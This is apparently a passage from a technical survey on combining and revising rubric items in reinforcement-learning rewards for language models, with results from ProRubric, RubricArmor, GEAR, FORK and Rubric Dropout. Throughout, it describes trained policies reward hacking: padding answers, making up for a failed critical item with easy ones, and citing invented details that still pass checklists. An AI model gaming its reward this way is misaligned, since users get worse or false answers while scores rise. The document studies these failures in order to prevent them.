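1. **Calibrate the judge** with padded and faulty responses, as for monitoring. If the holistic score hardly falls for a type of fault, write a default item for it.
2. **Collect disagreements.** Find about 100 pairs in which the checklist favors one response and the judge favors the other. Ask people which they would use, after telling them about any false claims.
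3. **Turn each answer into a limit.** Divide the difference in checklist scores by the difference in holistic scores. If people side with the judge, *α* must be above the result. If they side with the checklist, it must be below.
4. **Choose the value that satisfies the most pairs,** and check it on new ones.

Emails A and B show that *α* must be above 0.5. Suppose another pair contains a charming email that is too long and omits one of the earlier requests, and a plain one that meets every item. The charming email has a checklist score of 0.5 and a holistic score of 0.95, while the plain one has scores of 1.0 and 0.7. If the tenant prefers the plain email, *α* must be below 2. A value of 1 works for both pairs.

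The limits apply only to one judge on one scale. A judge that scores nearly everything between 7 and 9 needs a much larger weight than one that uses the full range, so the builder has to repeat the procedure after changing the judge.

Noise in the holistic score can also reverse the ranking. At a weight of 1, A leads B by 0.25, but if each holistic score varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, B will score higher about 19% of the time. Averaging four grades per response cuts this to about 4%. This is usually better than raising the weight, which would amplify the noise too.

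Keeping the holistic score's weight constant is safer unless a test shows that a declining weight works better, because the policy can learn to exploit the checklist at any stage. The builder should also monitor training with a different judge, since a holistic score in the reward is no longer independent evidence that the responses are improving.

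## Changing how the items are combined

Instead of adding a holistic score to the reward, a builder can keep the items and change the formula that combines their verdicts into one number. That would be enough if the harm came from summing the items rather than from what the list leaves out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* makes the strongest case against summing. Its rubrics are mostly long lists for medical, science, dialogue and writing prompts, so its numbers don't apply directly to short checklists extracted from instructions.

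### How easy items make up for a critical one

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical rubrics, using three random seeds. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which did not supply the training reward, graded the answers in two ways. The rubric score uses HealthBench's own criteria for each question, which resemble the training rubrics. The appropriateness score uses separate criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. On these criteria, DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched physicians' verdicts almost as well as physicians match each other (0.62 against 0.65 on a balanced accuracy measure).

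Training raised the rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. With the larger Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. When the researchers repeated the 4B runs and saved checkpoints, appropriateness had already dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 by step 50 of 300.

One HealthBench user writes only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria. The first requires an emergency referral that is brief and direct enough not to distract the parent from seeking care. The second requires the response to find out whether the baby needs emergency care, or to give advice for each likely situation.

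The researchers blame compensation, in which easy items make up for a failed critical one. When item scores are summed, each satisfied item adds a fixed amount to the reward, however hard it is to satisfy. A correct decision about whether a patient needs emergency care can count as much as a reminder to drink water, but the decision takes clinical reasoning that a small model often lacks. The model can therefore raise its reward more easily by adding reminders.

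### Testing the reward before training

The edits to 300 clinical answers described earlier test this argument without any training. The researchers measured how much the edits changed the reward, in points out of 100, under three methods: a plain sum of the items, the same items in groups where every item must be met, and their own method, ProRubric, which also rewrites the groups.

| Edit to the answer | Sum | Grouped, same wording | ProRubric |
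|---|---|---|---|
| Name a concrete item without analyzing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

When the item scores are summed, an answer that drops its key advice but names one more item should score about six points higher. Grouping the items removes the reward for naming more of them, as the researchers expected.

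The fourth row fits their account less well. If the key advice were a listed item, removing it should lose the credit for the whole group, but the reward fell by only 0.8 points. Grouping therefore did not make this reward sensitive to the most important sentence. The group may already have been failing, so that it had no credit left to lose, or the judge may have found the advice elsewhere in the answer.

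### Groups that must hold together

ProRubric divides a rubric's items into two to five groups, which the paper calls dimensions. A group earns credit only if the response satisfies every item in it:

$$R=\frac{\sum_k W_k\prod_{i\in I_k}q_i}{\sum_k W_k},\qquad W_k=\sum_{i\in I_k}|w_i|$$

Here *I<sub>k</sub>* is the set of items in group *k*, and *q<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the response complies with item *i* and 0 if not. For an item that describes a fault, complying means avoiding the fault. Each group's weight is the combined weight of its items.

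Grouping items changes how much a policy gains from satisfying any one of them. Suppose a policy satisfies four equally weighted items independently. If the items are summed, expected reward rises with the chance of satisfying one item at a rate of a quarter of their combined weight. If they are grouped, so that the policy gets credit only when all four hold, the rate is the combined weight times the chance that the other three hold. That is an eighth of the combined weight if each of the three holds half the time, and 73% of it if each holds nine times out of ten. The policy therefore gains little from satisfying one easy item in a group it usually fails.

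In ProRubric, each group's description also ends with a failure clause, a condition under which the group gets no credit whatever else the response contains. A language model writes the groups and clauses once, before training, and the judge then gives one verdict per group.

For a question about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric turned 32 items into four groups:

| Group | Weight | Fails if the answer, for example, |
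|---|---|---|
| Recognizing the emergency | 59 | presents the situation as non-urgent |
| Possible causes | 118 | offers only harmless explanations |
| Expected tests | 36 | leaves out scans of both regions |
| Clear communication | 20 | uses unexplained jargon |

The researchers still add the groups' scores together, so passing some groups can make up for failing another. An answer that passes the last three groups but never sends the patient to a hospital would score 174 out of 233, or 0.75. A builder who considers the emergency decisive would have to give that group more weight or set the whole reward to zero when an answer fails it.

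### One score for the whole list

Another way to avoid a sum is to let the judge combine the items. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation, and they call the weighted sum explicit aggregation. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the prompt, the response and the whole rubric, then gives a single rating from 1 to 10 for how well the response satisfies the rubric.

In their medical and science experiments, implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. Compared with training on a judge's rating without a rubric, it improved scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. They describe fixed weighted sums as easier to interpret but sometimes brittle, because someone has to choose the weights. They used weights of 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls.

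Their smaller experiment on HealthBench prompts is closer to checklist extraction, because a model wrote one version of the rubrics without a reference answer.

| Reward in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Implicit, rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Implicit, rubric written by people | 34.8% |
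| Implicit, rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics written from the question alone still did better than a rating without a rubric. However, HealthBench mostly rewards answers for including things, so these scores provide little evidence about faults the rubric doesn't list. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge in both training and evaluation, so a policy that learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would have benefited in the final score too.

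### Controls on unchanged items

To test whether the sum was responsible, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* kept the medical items and varied other parts of the training. All results are for the 4B model, averaged over three seeds.

| Reward in training | Appropriateness | Rubric score | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
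| Sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Grouped, same wording | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |

Grouping the items recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, or about a third. Since the wording stayed the same, this is good evidence that summing the items causes some of the loss. But none of these rewards brought appropriateness back to 54.1. Even ProRubric recovered less than 40% of the loss, and the model trained with it still wrote answers more than three times as long as the untrained model's.

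The researchers tripled the weight of critical items and gave formatting and duplicate items zero weight, but this did not help. An item's assigned weight may also differ from its actual influence on the total score. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* points out that, when a judge scores items on a continuous scale, an item counts for more if the judge's scores for passes and failures on it are further apart.

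Scoring the whole list at once is a less clean test than grouping. A judge that gives a complete answer one rating can lower that rating for a fault that no item mentions, even when told to go by the list. The score of 36.7 may therefore be partly due to the judge having compensated for missing items.

The improvement doesn't seem to come from strictness. A version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each group reached 36.3, almost the same as the all-or-nothing version. Merging all the items into a single group gave 36.9, but about two-thirds of the sets of responses that GRPO compared received identical rewards, so the policy learned nothing from them. The rubric score fell to 33.5.

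ProRubric's small lead over plain grouping is also uncertain. DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote ProRubric's groups and graded appropriateness. When GPT-5.6-luna graded the same models, appropriateness was 22.4 with plain grouping, 21.6 with the single score and 20.3 with ProRubric, compared with 14.4 with the sum and 33.7 before training. Under both judges, each alternative beats the sum, but none matches the untrained model.

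The medical data did not cause this damage when used without reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning the same model on the rubric dataset's example answers, each the best of six by rubric score, raised appropriateness to 66.3 but lowered accuracy on MedQA, a medical exam, by 5.7 points. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of summing the items either, since fine-tuning trains the model to copy finished answers instead of searching for whatever scores well.

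### Why medicine suffers and writing improves

To compare domains, the researchers asked four general questions about answers to 200 prompts in each: whether the answer deals with the main request first, fits the user's situation, leaves out needless material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. They also had two judges compare pairs of answers without a rubric. The last two columns give the share of decided pairs in which each judge preferred the untrained model's answer to that of the model trained on the sum.

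| Domain | Change with the sum | Change with ProRubric | Untrained preferred, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Untrained preferred, GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Medicine may be affected most because its rubrics give credit for merely mentioning an item. In other domains, naming an item without analyzing it raised the reward much less (by 2.4 points in dialogue and 1.3 in writing) or lowered it (by 0.8 in science). A typical science item requires a derivation, which a model can't provide by naming a term.

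Science answers still got worse on the four questions because adding correct but unrequested material raised the reward in every domain, by 10.8 points in science and 22.7 in medicine. Whether the longer science answers were worse overall depends on the reader. DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost always preferred them for their completeness, though they nearly always failed its own test for needless material.

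In science, grouping the items without rewording them or scoring the list as a whole recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric, which also rewrites the items, recovered 7.5. The content of the list therefore mattered at least as much in this domain as the formula for combining the items.

The improvement in writing is harder to explain, because unrequested material raised the reward there too, by 18.9 points. The researchers leave this open and note that they can't separate the effect of the kind of task from that of the kind of rubric, because the science rubrics averaged 7.5 items and the others 27 to 32. Results for an email checklist might be closer to those for the writing rubrics than the medical ones, but such a checklist has far fewer items than either. None of the four questions directly tests whether an answer is true, so the writing answers could have improved on those questions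 and still contained more invented facts.

### Regrouping the landlord checklist

Grouping checklist items doesn't penalize a fault that none of them covers. In the landlord emails, A is accurate but too long, B cites an invented lease clause, and C has no faults. If the builder puts all four items into one group, A fails on length and gets 0, while B and C satisfy the group and get the full reward of 1. B's lead over A grows from 0.25 to 1 because failing one listed item now loses the whole reward, and the invented clause still doesn't lower it.

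A failure clause can supply the missing requirement: "Fails if the email states a detail about the tenancy that the tenant did not provide." The table gives each email's reward and, in the last column, the share of emails with an invented clause. That share is calculated from the earlier mix of emails using the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, assuming *β* = 0.1 and a perfect judge.

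| How the items combine | A | B | C | Emails with an invented clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of four items | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 28% |
| One group of four | 0 | 1 | 1 | 33% |
| One group of four, with the clause | 0 | 0 | 1 | Under 0.1% |
| Length separate, other three grouped with the clause | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | Under 0.1% |

Inventions are slightly more common with grouping alone than with the sum, because the accurate but overlong emails disappear. Adding the clause almost eliminates inventions. The last arrangement is the most practical, since it still ranks A above B when no email in the batch is like C.

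It also works fairly well with an unreliable judge. A still scores higher than B on average if the judge never flags an honest email and misses fewer than two-thirds of the inventions. But wrongly flagging an honest email cuts its reward by three-quarters, so the builder should test the clause on honest emails first.

A failure clause adds a requirement and changes how the items combine, but the builder still has to know what to forbid. The clause resembles a default item that can void its own group, whereas the vetoes described earlier void the entire reward.

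### Items that depend on one another

Grouping treats all the items in a group alike, but sometimes only one item depends on another. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards that give credit for an item even though the response fails a condition that the credit depends on. For example, an answer might earn points for using evidence even though the evidence is false.

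Their method, GEAR, links each item to its prerequisites and reduces its credit when they probably fail:

$$\hat q_i=p_i\prod_{j}\left(\hat q_j+(1-\hat q_j)\lambda_{ji}\right)$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the judge's score for item *i*, the product runs over the item's prerequisites, and *λ<sub>ji</sub>* is the share of credit the item keeps if prerequisite *j* fails. This share is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for a condition that decides whether the item applies.

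Suppose an email mentions both earlier requests but invents their dates. The builder adds the item "Every detail about the earlier requests comes from the tenant" and makes it a strong prerequisite for the mention. If the judge scores the new item 0.1, the mention keeps 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 of its credit. Like grouping, this works only if someone has written the prerequisite.

With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy, GEAR scored 62.9 on a set of HealthBench questions, compared with 56.7 for the sum. A strict version, in which a failed prerequisite removed all the credit, scored 54.6. Lv and colleagues consider strict rules brittle because one mistaken verdict can remove valid credit. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, by contrast, strict grouping raised the rubric score. The studies used different rubrics and judges, so neither settles how strict a rule should be. Lv and colleagues tested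 only on benchmarks that come with their own rubrics, so their results don't show whether GEAR protects requirements that a rubric leaves out.

A simpler rule divides items into essential and additional ones. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, used it to train a model that answers questions about images. A response gets zero reward if it fails one essential item or only partly satisfies two. Additional items count only if the response passes this check. The full method beat training with exact answer checks by 0.8 to 1.7 points across 15 benchmarks, but it also graded the items differently, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of this rule alone.

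*Eat Your Precision* changes both the items and the formula. Its FORK reward combines recall, which is the ordinary rubric score, with precision, the share of sentences in a response that are both necessary and correct:

$$r=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\beta^2\,\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

In this formula, *β* sets the relative importance of recall and is unrelated to the KL penalty. High recall can't make up for very low precision. The FORK-trained model beat its base model on 68.0% of medical prompts, far more than a model trained on the ordinary rubric reward did.

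FORK also outperformed a version that added necessity and correctness to the sum as two default items. This result supports the new formula, but the gain could also come from FORK checking each sentence, since a default item gets one verdict for the whole response.

A response with one serious falsehood can still receive the higher reward. If B has six sentences and one contains the invented clause, its precision is 5/6 and its reward, with *β* at 1, is 0.91. A has perfect precision if every sentence is necessary, but its recall of 0.75 limits its reward to 0.86. FORK suits long answers that accumulate errors, but scoring a short email in which one invention is unacceptable requires a failure clause or a heavily weighted item.

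### Is the sum or the missing item to blame?

Mahmoud and colleagues attributed a similar fall in quality to failures that their rubrics left unspecified. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* presents adding up item scores as a rival explanation, but the two explanations conflict less than that implies. Adding up scores allows compensation, where a response fails a listed item and earns the points elsewhere. Email B fails no listed item, so the fault lies entirely with the list.

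The medical answers have both problems. Compensation lets the model earn points for reminders while getting the emergency decision wrong. The model can also hide a correct referral among thousands of characters, and the researchers acknowledge that no item in their rubrics forbids this.

An additional experiment in the paper helps to separate the two. The researchers added one fixed item to every rubric, asking the response to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. Appropriateness then changed as follows:

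| How the items combine | Original items | With the added item |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |
| One score for the whole list | 36.7 | 44.1 |

Adding the item to the plain sum gained 8.2 points, nearly as much as the 8.9 from grouping the original items. The paper's claim that only changes to the aggregation reduce the collapse is therefore too strong. The researchers leave this item out of ProRubric because it nearly duplicates the physician criteria. That is a fair reason not to count the item as a success of their method, but the overlap also makes it a direct test of adding a missing requirement to a rubric.

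The two repairs also work well together. ProRubric alone added 10.8 points, the item alone added 8.2, and both together added 17.1, close to the 19.0 expected if they fixed entirely separate problems. The item helped even though the training judge applied it poorly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the failures that judge had recorded on the untrained model's answers and found about half of them unwarranted.

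Even the best result in the table leaves ten points of the loss. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 brought ProRubric to 48.0 without the added item, while its rubric score still rose to 30.5. The same penalty left the sum at 27.9.

A new formula for combining the items probably helps more when the checklist is long. A response scored on 30 items can easily make up the points it loses on a critical one, so grouping the items is worth trying. This is harder with only four items, and the first thing to fix in such a short list is usually a missing requirement.

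## Changing the items before and during training

Failure clauses and prerequisites help only with faults someone has already thought of. To find the others, a builder can look for bad responses that score well. Candidate-based extraction shows the extractor sample responses, but it doesn't test whether a bad response could pass the finished checklist. A builder can run that test before training, then keep revising the items as the policy changes.

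### Attacking the list before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, introduced a procedure called RubricArmor that tries to break each list and then repairs it. They call the lists rubrics, but a model writes each one from the prompt alone, so they are checklists in the sense used here. The procedure works as follows:

1. A model writes a first list from the prompt.
2. An attacker writes a complete answer that should satisfy every item and still fail the task. It also states what is wrong with the answer.
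3. A judge grades the answer item by item. The attack counts only if the answer gets full marks.
4. A quality judge, which sees the prompt, the answer and the alleged fault but not the list, decides whether the fault is real and does substantial harm.
5. A repair model makes the smallest change to the list that would catch this fault and similar ones.
6. The first judge grades the same answer again. The change stands only if the answer now fails an item and a reviewer confirms that the list still accepts other valid answers.

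Steps 2 to 6 repeat for up to seven rounds, or until three rounds in a row produce no accepted change.

In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original list checks only the capital, so the answer gets full marks. The repaired list adds the missing factual check. In another example, an item asks for a definition of convergence without stating what the definition must contain, so a wrong explanation passes. The repaired item includes the correct meaning.

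An attacker should write answers like email B, which meets all four items of the landlord checklist but cites an invented lease clause. A repair might add the item "Every detail about the tenancy comes from the tenant's message". B would then fail an item, so RubricArmor could accept the change. But RubricArmor weights all items equally, so B would only tie with email A, which is accurate but too long. A builder who wants A to rank higher should grade both emails in step 6 and give the new item more weight.

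The researchers measured the quality of the lists by using them to choose between pairs of responses in nine test sets, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

| How the list is made | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written from the prompt, no repair | 70.1% |
| Repaired after a model describes possible faults | 71.7% |
| Repaired using an answer that satisfies the list, with no deliberate fault | 72.8% |
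| Full RubricArmor | 77.1% |

Asking a model to criticize its own list therefore achieves little. Most of the gain came from writing a deliberately bad answer and checking that it was bad. The best of the other methods tested reached 74.0%. On one benchmark, the lists grew only from an average of 4.36 items to 4.66, so many repairs must have reworded or replaced items instead of adding new ones.

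Yang, Zhang and colleagues also trained three small policies with GRPO on 2,000 WildChat prompts. The lists stayed fixed during training, so comparing repaired and unrepaired lists isolates the effect of the repairs. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's length-controlled AlpacaEval score rose from 28.9 before training to 30.2 with unrepaired lists and 33.6 with repaired ones.

They then tested the policies on difficult HealthBench questions, using physicians' criteria not used in training. For the same model, repairing the lists raised accuracy from 22.3 to 23.8 and communication quality from 53.2 to 56.3. For the smallest policy, accuracy was slightly lower with repaired lists (20.0 versus 20.4). These results are encouraging because the training lists were extracted from ordinary prompts. But HealthBench consists mostly of presence items, so it is a weak test of whether repaired lists prevent invention.

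### Adding items from pairs of responses

Training produces real examples of how a policy exploits a list, which an attacker can only guess at. Online Rubrics Elicitation compares responses from the current policy with responses from either the original model or an earlier version of the policy. When they differ in a way the existing items don't cover, o3-mini writes a new item and gives it a positive weight. It also looks for signs of reward hacking. Its instructions require each new item to come from one of the two responses. After eight comparisons per prompt, another call merges duplicates.

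A theoretical result supports adding items in this way. Let *g<sub>U</sub>* be the direction in which training would change the weights if the list were complete, and *g<sub>R</sub>* the direction under the current list. For rewards that add up item weights, the difference between them has an upper bound:

$$\|g_U-g_R\|\leq\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\|^2}\;\sum_{i\in\text{missing}}|w_i|$$

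The square root measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its weights, and the sum is the total weight of the missing items. Adding a genuine missing requirement lowers the bound, and heavier requirements lower it more. But the actual error may be far below the bound. For example, a missing item that every response satisfies causes no error.

The experiments started from human-written rubrics, not extracted checklists. All trained models in this table began as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The GPQA column comes from separate runs on expert questions.

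| Items used in training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
| Fixed human list | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| Fixed list and RLCF's universal requirement | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 |
| New items from single responses | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
| New items from pairs, against the original model | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 37.6 |
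| New items from pairs, against an earlier policy | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

Items drawn from pairs of responses beat the fixed list on every measure. They also beat items drawn from single responses, probably because a comparison makes faults easier to see. However, the largest gain, 8.6 points on AlpacaEval, shrinks to 2.4 with length control, so much of it may come from longer answers. On the length-controlled score, the universal requirement did almost as well as comparing responses with those of an earlier policy, and it needs no new items during training.

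For the glyoxal question described earlier, the method added an item that requires temperatures, yields and times to fit well-known reactions. This item could catch the dangerous reaction temperature that the original penalties would miss. Other new items require a concise answer and a plan that starts from glyoxal, although the original list already required glyoxal.

### Evolving lists for research reports

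In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search for sources and write long reports with citations. Their checklists use information that an extractor would not get from the instruction alone. Before training, a model searches the web for each question and writes a first set of items from the results. For prompts from Gunjal and colleagues' dataset, the existing rubrics are the first set. These items stay on the checklist throughout training.

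At each step, GPT-4.1 receives the whole group of responses, their search results and the current items. It can write a positive item for a strength or relevant fact in a response that the current items don't cover, or a negative item for a bad habit in the responses. For example, a negative item can penalize a policy for copying retrieved text word for word, which can improve its citation score.

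To keep the list short, the system removes added items on which all responses in the group score the same. From the rest, it keeps a fixed number whose scores vary most. This saves judging effort but can remove useful safeguards. For example, once the policy stops copying its sources, all responses score the same on the item against copying, so the system removes it. If the policy starts copying again, GPT-4.1 has to detect the problem again. Builders should therefore exempt items about serious faults from removal, as Shao and colleagues do for the items they write before training.

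DR Tulu's average score on four benchmarks rose from 53.9 after supervised fine-tuning to 65.6 after reinforcement learning. That gain comes from the entire reinforcement learning stage, including separate rewards for format, searching and citations, so it doesn't measure how much evolving the items helped compared with keeping a fixed list.

### Rewording and reweighting existing items

Sometimes the list has the right item but its wording is too loose. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent, a tube that holds an artery open. The rubric requires the answer to ask where the patient lives, but a response that only mentions that guidelines differ by region still gets credit.

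To measure how common this is, they took 1,000 responses that a judge had credited with meeting an item and deleted the content the item required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. An item can therefore be on the checklist but have little influence on what the policy must write.

MetaRubric pauses training after each stage so that a model can compare recent responses with the rubric and rewrite one ambiguous item. For example, the model might change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". The rewrite is kept only if it makes the judge agree more with a reference panel on held-out responses and a separate review finds that the requirement is unchanged. MetaRubric also gives more weight to groups of items that the policy often fails, within limits that keep optional items from outweighing essential ones.

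These rules keep the rubric from drifting toward whatever the policy already does, but they also block new requirements. MetaRubric could clarify an existing item about invented lease clauses, but it would never add that item if it were missing.

In the study, which used medical rubrics, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the difficult HealthBench questions was 13.0 with MetaRubric and 10.6 with ordinary GRPO. But MetaRubric also changes how the judge awards credit, so a better test of the revisions keeps those changes and freezes only the rubric's wording and weights. Freezing them lowered the score by 3.2 points, to about 9.9, which is below ordinary GRPO. With only one run per configuration, this could be noise, or MetaRubric's other changes could do harm without the revisions.

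Fan and Yoon also trained a new policy on the final rubric from the start. It scored 9.0, only slightly above the 8.8 before training. They suggest that the revisions helped because they matched the policy's errors at each stage. If so, a builder can't assume that a rubric refined during one run will work as well in the next.

*Check Your Work* (Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) keeps the checklist written for each prompt and changes only the weights of its items. Its method, DIVA, gives more weight to the items that best separate the current group of responses. With Qwen3-8B, DIVA improved the AlpacaEval win rate by 11.8% and outperformed existing checklist methods, so adjusting the weights can evidently improve overall quality.

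But DIVA can't weight a requirement that isn't on the list. In a group containing emails A and B, length is the only item that separates them, so it would get the most weight, and B would still score higher than A despite its invented clause.

### Hiding items instead of adding them

*Rubric Dropout* keeps the list unchanged but hides a random share of its items at each training step, always leaving at least three. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same remaining items, so their rewards stay comparable. Hiding items is meant to stop the policy from relying on a trick that satisfies one particular item, since that item will often be absent.

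The experiments used long medical and science rubrics, and two judges graded the policies every 20 steps on separate benchmarks. In the ordinary medical run with Qwen3-8B, the score from the stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined. The training judge's score kept rising to 72%, and the gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. In science, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

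Hiding about half of the items reduced the later decline. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the 8B model.

| Benchmark | Training | Highest score | Average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | All items | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine | About half hidden | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | All items | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | About half hidden | 69.8 | 57.4 |

The late-training gains were up to 2.0 points in medicine, before rounding, and 7.0 in science. But in both subjects, stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a better model than continuing to step 600 with half the items hidden. Dropout is therefore most useful when a builder can't tell where the peak is. Hiding 60% of the items lowered the medical score to 27.7, perhaps because too few items remained to define a good answer.

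Most configurations were run only once. Two runs of a smaller 4B model with the same medical dropout settings scored 23.1 and 26.2 late in training. That difference is larger than the medical gain at 8B, so the science result is more convincing.

Long rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words. If three items express the same requirement and each is hidden independently with a 50% chance, all three are hidden only 12.5% of the time. Block Dropout groups items with similar wording and hides each group together, so the requirement is hidden about half the time. With an 8B model, this added 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science compared with hiding items independently.

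The study can't isolate the effect of omission because both judges grade against lists. When they disagree about the same item, at least one is wrong. A decline in the stronger judge's score could come from training on the weaker judge's mistakes, or from requirements that appear in the benchmark's lists but not in the training rubrics. A fault that neither list covers would not affect either score, so detecting it would require a rubric-free comparison.

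With the landlord checklist, dropout makes training reinforce B's invented clause a quarter less often but never penalizes it. Suppose training hides one of the four items at random. When it hides the length item, A and B both score 1, so a group of just these two produces no update. In the other three-quarters of cases, B scores higher and training reinforces the clause.

### What changing the list costs

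Finding gaps takes many more model calls than extracting a list once. A successful RubricArmor round that adds an item to the landlord checklist takes at least 13 calls: one to write the bad answer, four to grade it, one to confirm the fault, one to repair the list, five to grade the answer again and one to review the change. One such round for each of RLCF's 130,000 instructions would take about 1.7 million calls. These calls are made only once, and rounds where the attack fails take fewer. Online elicitation adds eight comparisons and a merging step every time a prompt comes up in training.

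Changing the items also makes rewards from different times incomparable. When an item against invented details is added to the landlord checklist, B's reward drops from 1 to 0.80 although the email is the same. A reward curve may therefore fall because the list has become stricter, or rise because recent items are easy. GRPO still works as long as all responses in a group are graded on the same list. To track progress, the builder needs to grade every checkpoint on a frozen copy of the original list and also run the rubric-free comparisons.

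New items can reduce the original items' share of the total weight. In the glyoxal example, the original list offered 51 points for desirable features. Comparing responses with those of the original model led to 13 more items, worth another 43 points. The requirement that the plan produce the right compound is worth 5 points, so its share fell from 9.8% to 5.3%. All 13 new items have positive weights, and several give points for more material, such as an economic analysis and advice on larger-scale production. Such additions could recreate the imbalance between presence and absence items that Mahmoud and colleagues found. Reserving a fixed share of the total weight for critical items prevents new items from reducing that share.

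The most serious problem is that new items reflect the blind spots of the model that writes them. If both emails in a pair cite invented clauses, comparing them won't expose the invention. If only one does, the model may mistake the citation for a strength and add "Cites the relevant lease clause", which would reward the invention. In RubricArmor, one model by default serves as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer, so a fault it doesn't recognize can go undetected at every stage. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality judge's errors can carry over into the repaired list. Using a quality judge from a different model family should help, as would having people read a sample of the new items.

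### When to stop adding items

A new item should have to pass a test. The builder should add it only if all three of these conditions hold:

- A response satisfies the whole current list but has a fault that the user would reject.
- The new item fails that response and passes a similar one without the fault.
- No existing item already covers the fault. If one does, the builder should fix its wording, its weight or the judge.

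RubricArmor's limit of three unsuccessful rounds is a reasonable place to stop for a single prompt, but it doesn't prove the list is complete. An attacker with a 50% chance of finding a particular gap in each round will miss it three times in a row about one time in eight.

To estimate how many lists in the whole training set can still be broken, the builder can choose 100 prompts at random and attack their lists with a model that wasn't used to repair them. If no attack succeeds, the share of lists this model could break is probably below 3%. If five succeed, the share could be as high as 11%. When it is low enough for the intended use, the builder should freeze the lists and start training.

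During training, the lists should stay frozen unless monitoring shows a fall in aspects of quality they don't cover. The builder then reads the worst responses, adds any items that pass the test and resumes from a checkpoint saved before the fall. A second run from the same checkpoint with the old lists shows whether the new items helped. If two rounds of additions in a row bring no improvement on held-out criteria or in rubric-free comparisons, the builder should stop adding items and use the best earlier checkpoint.
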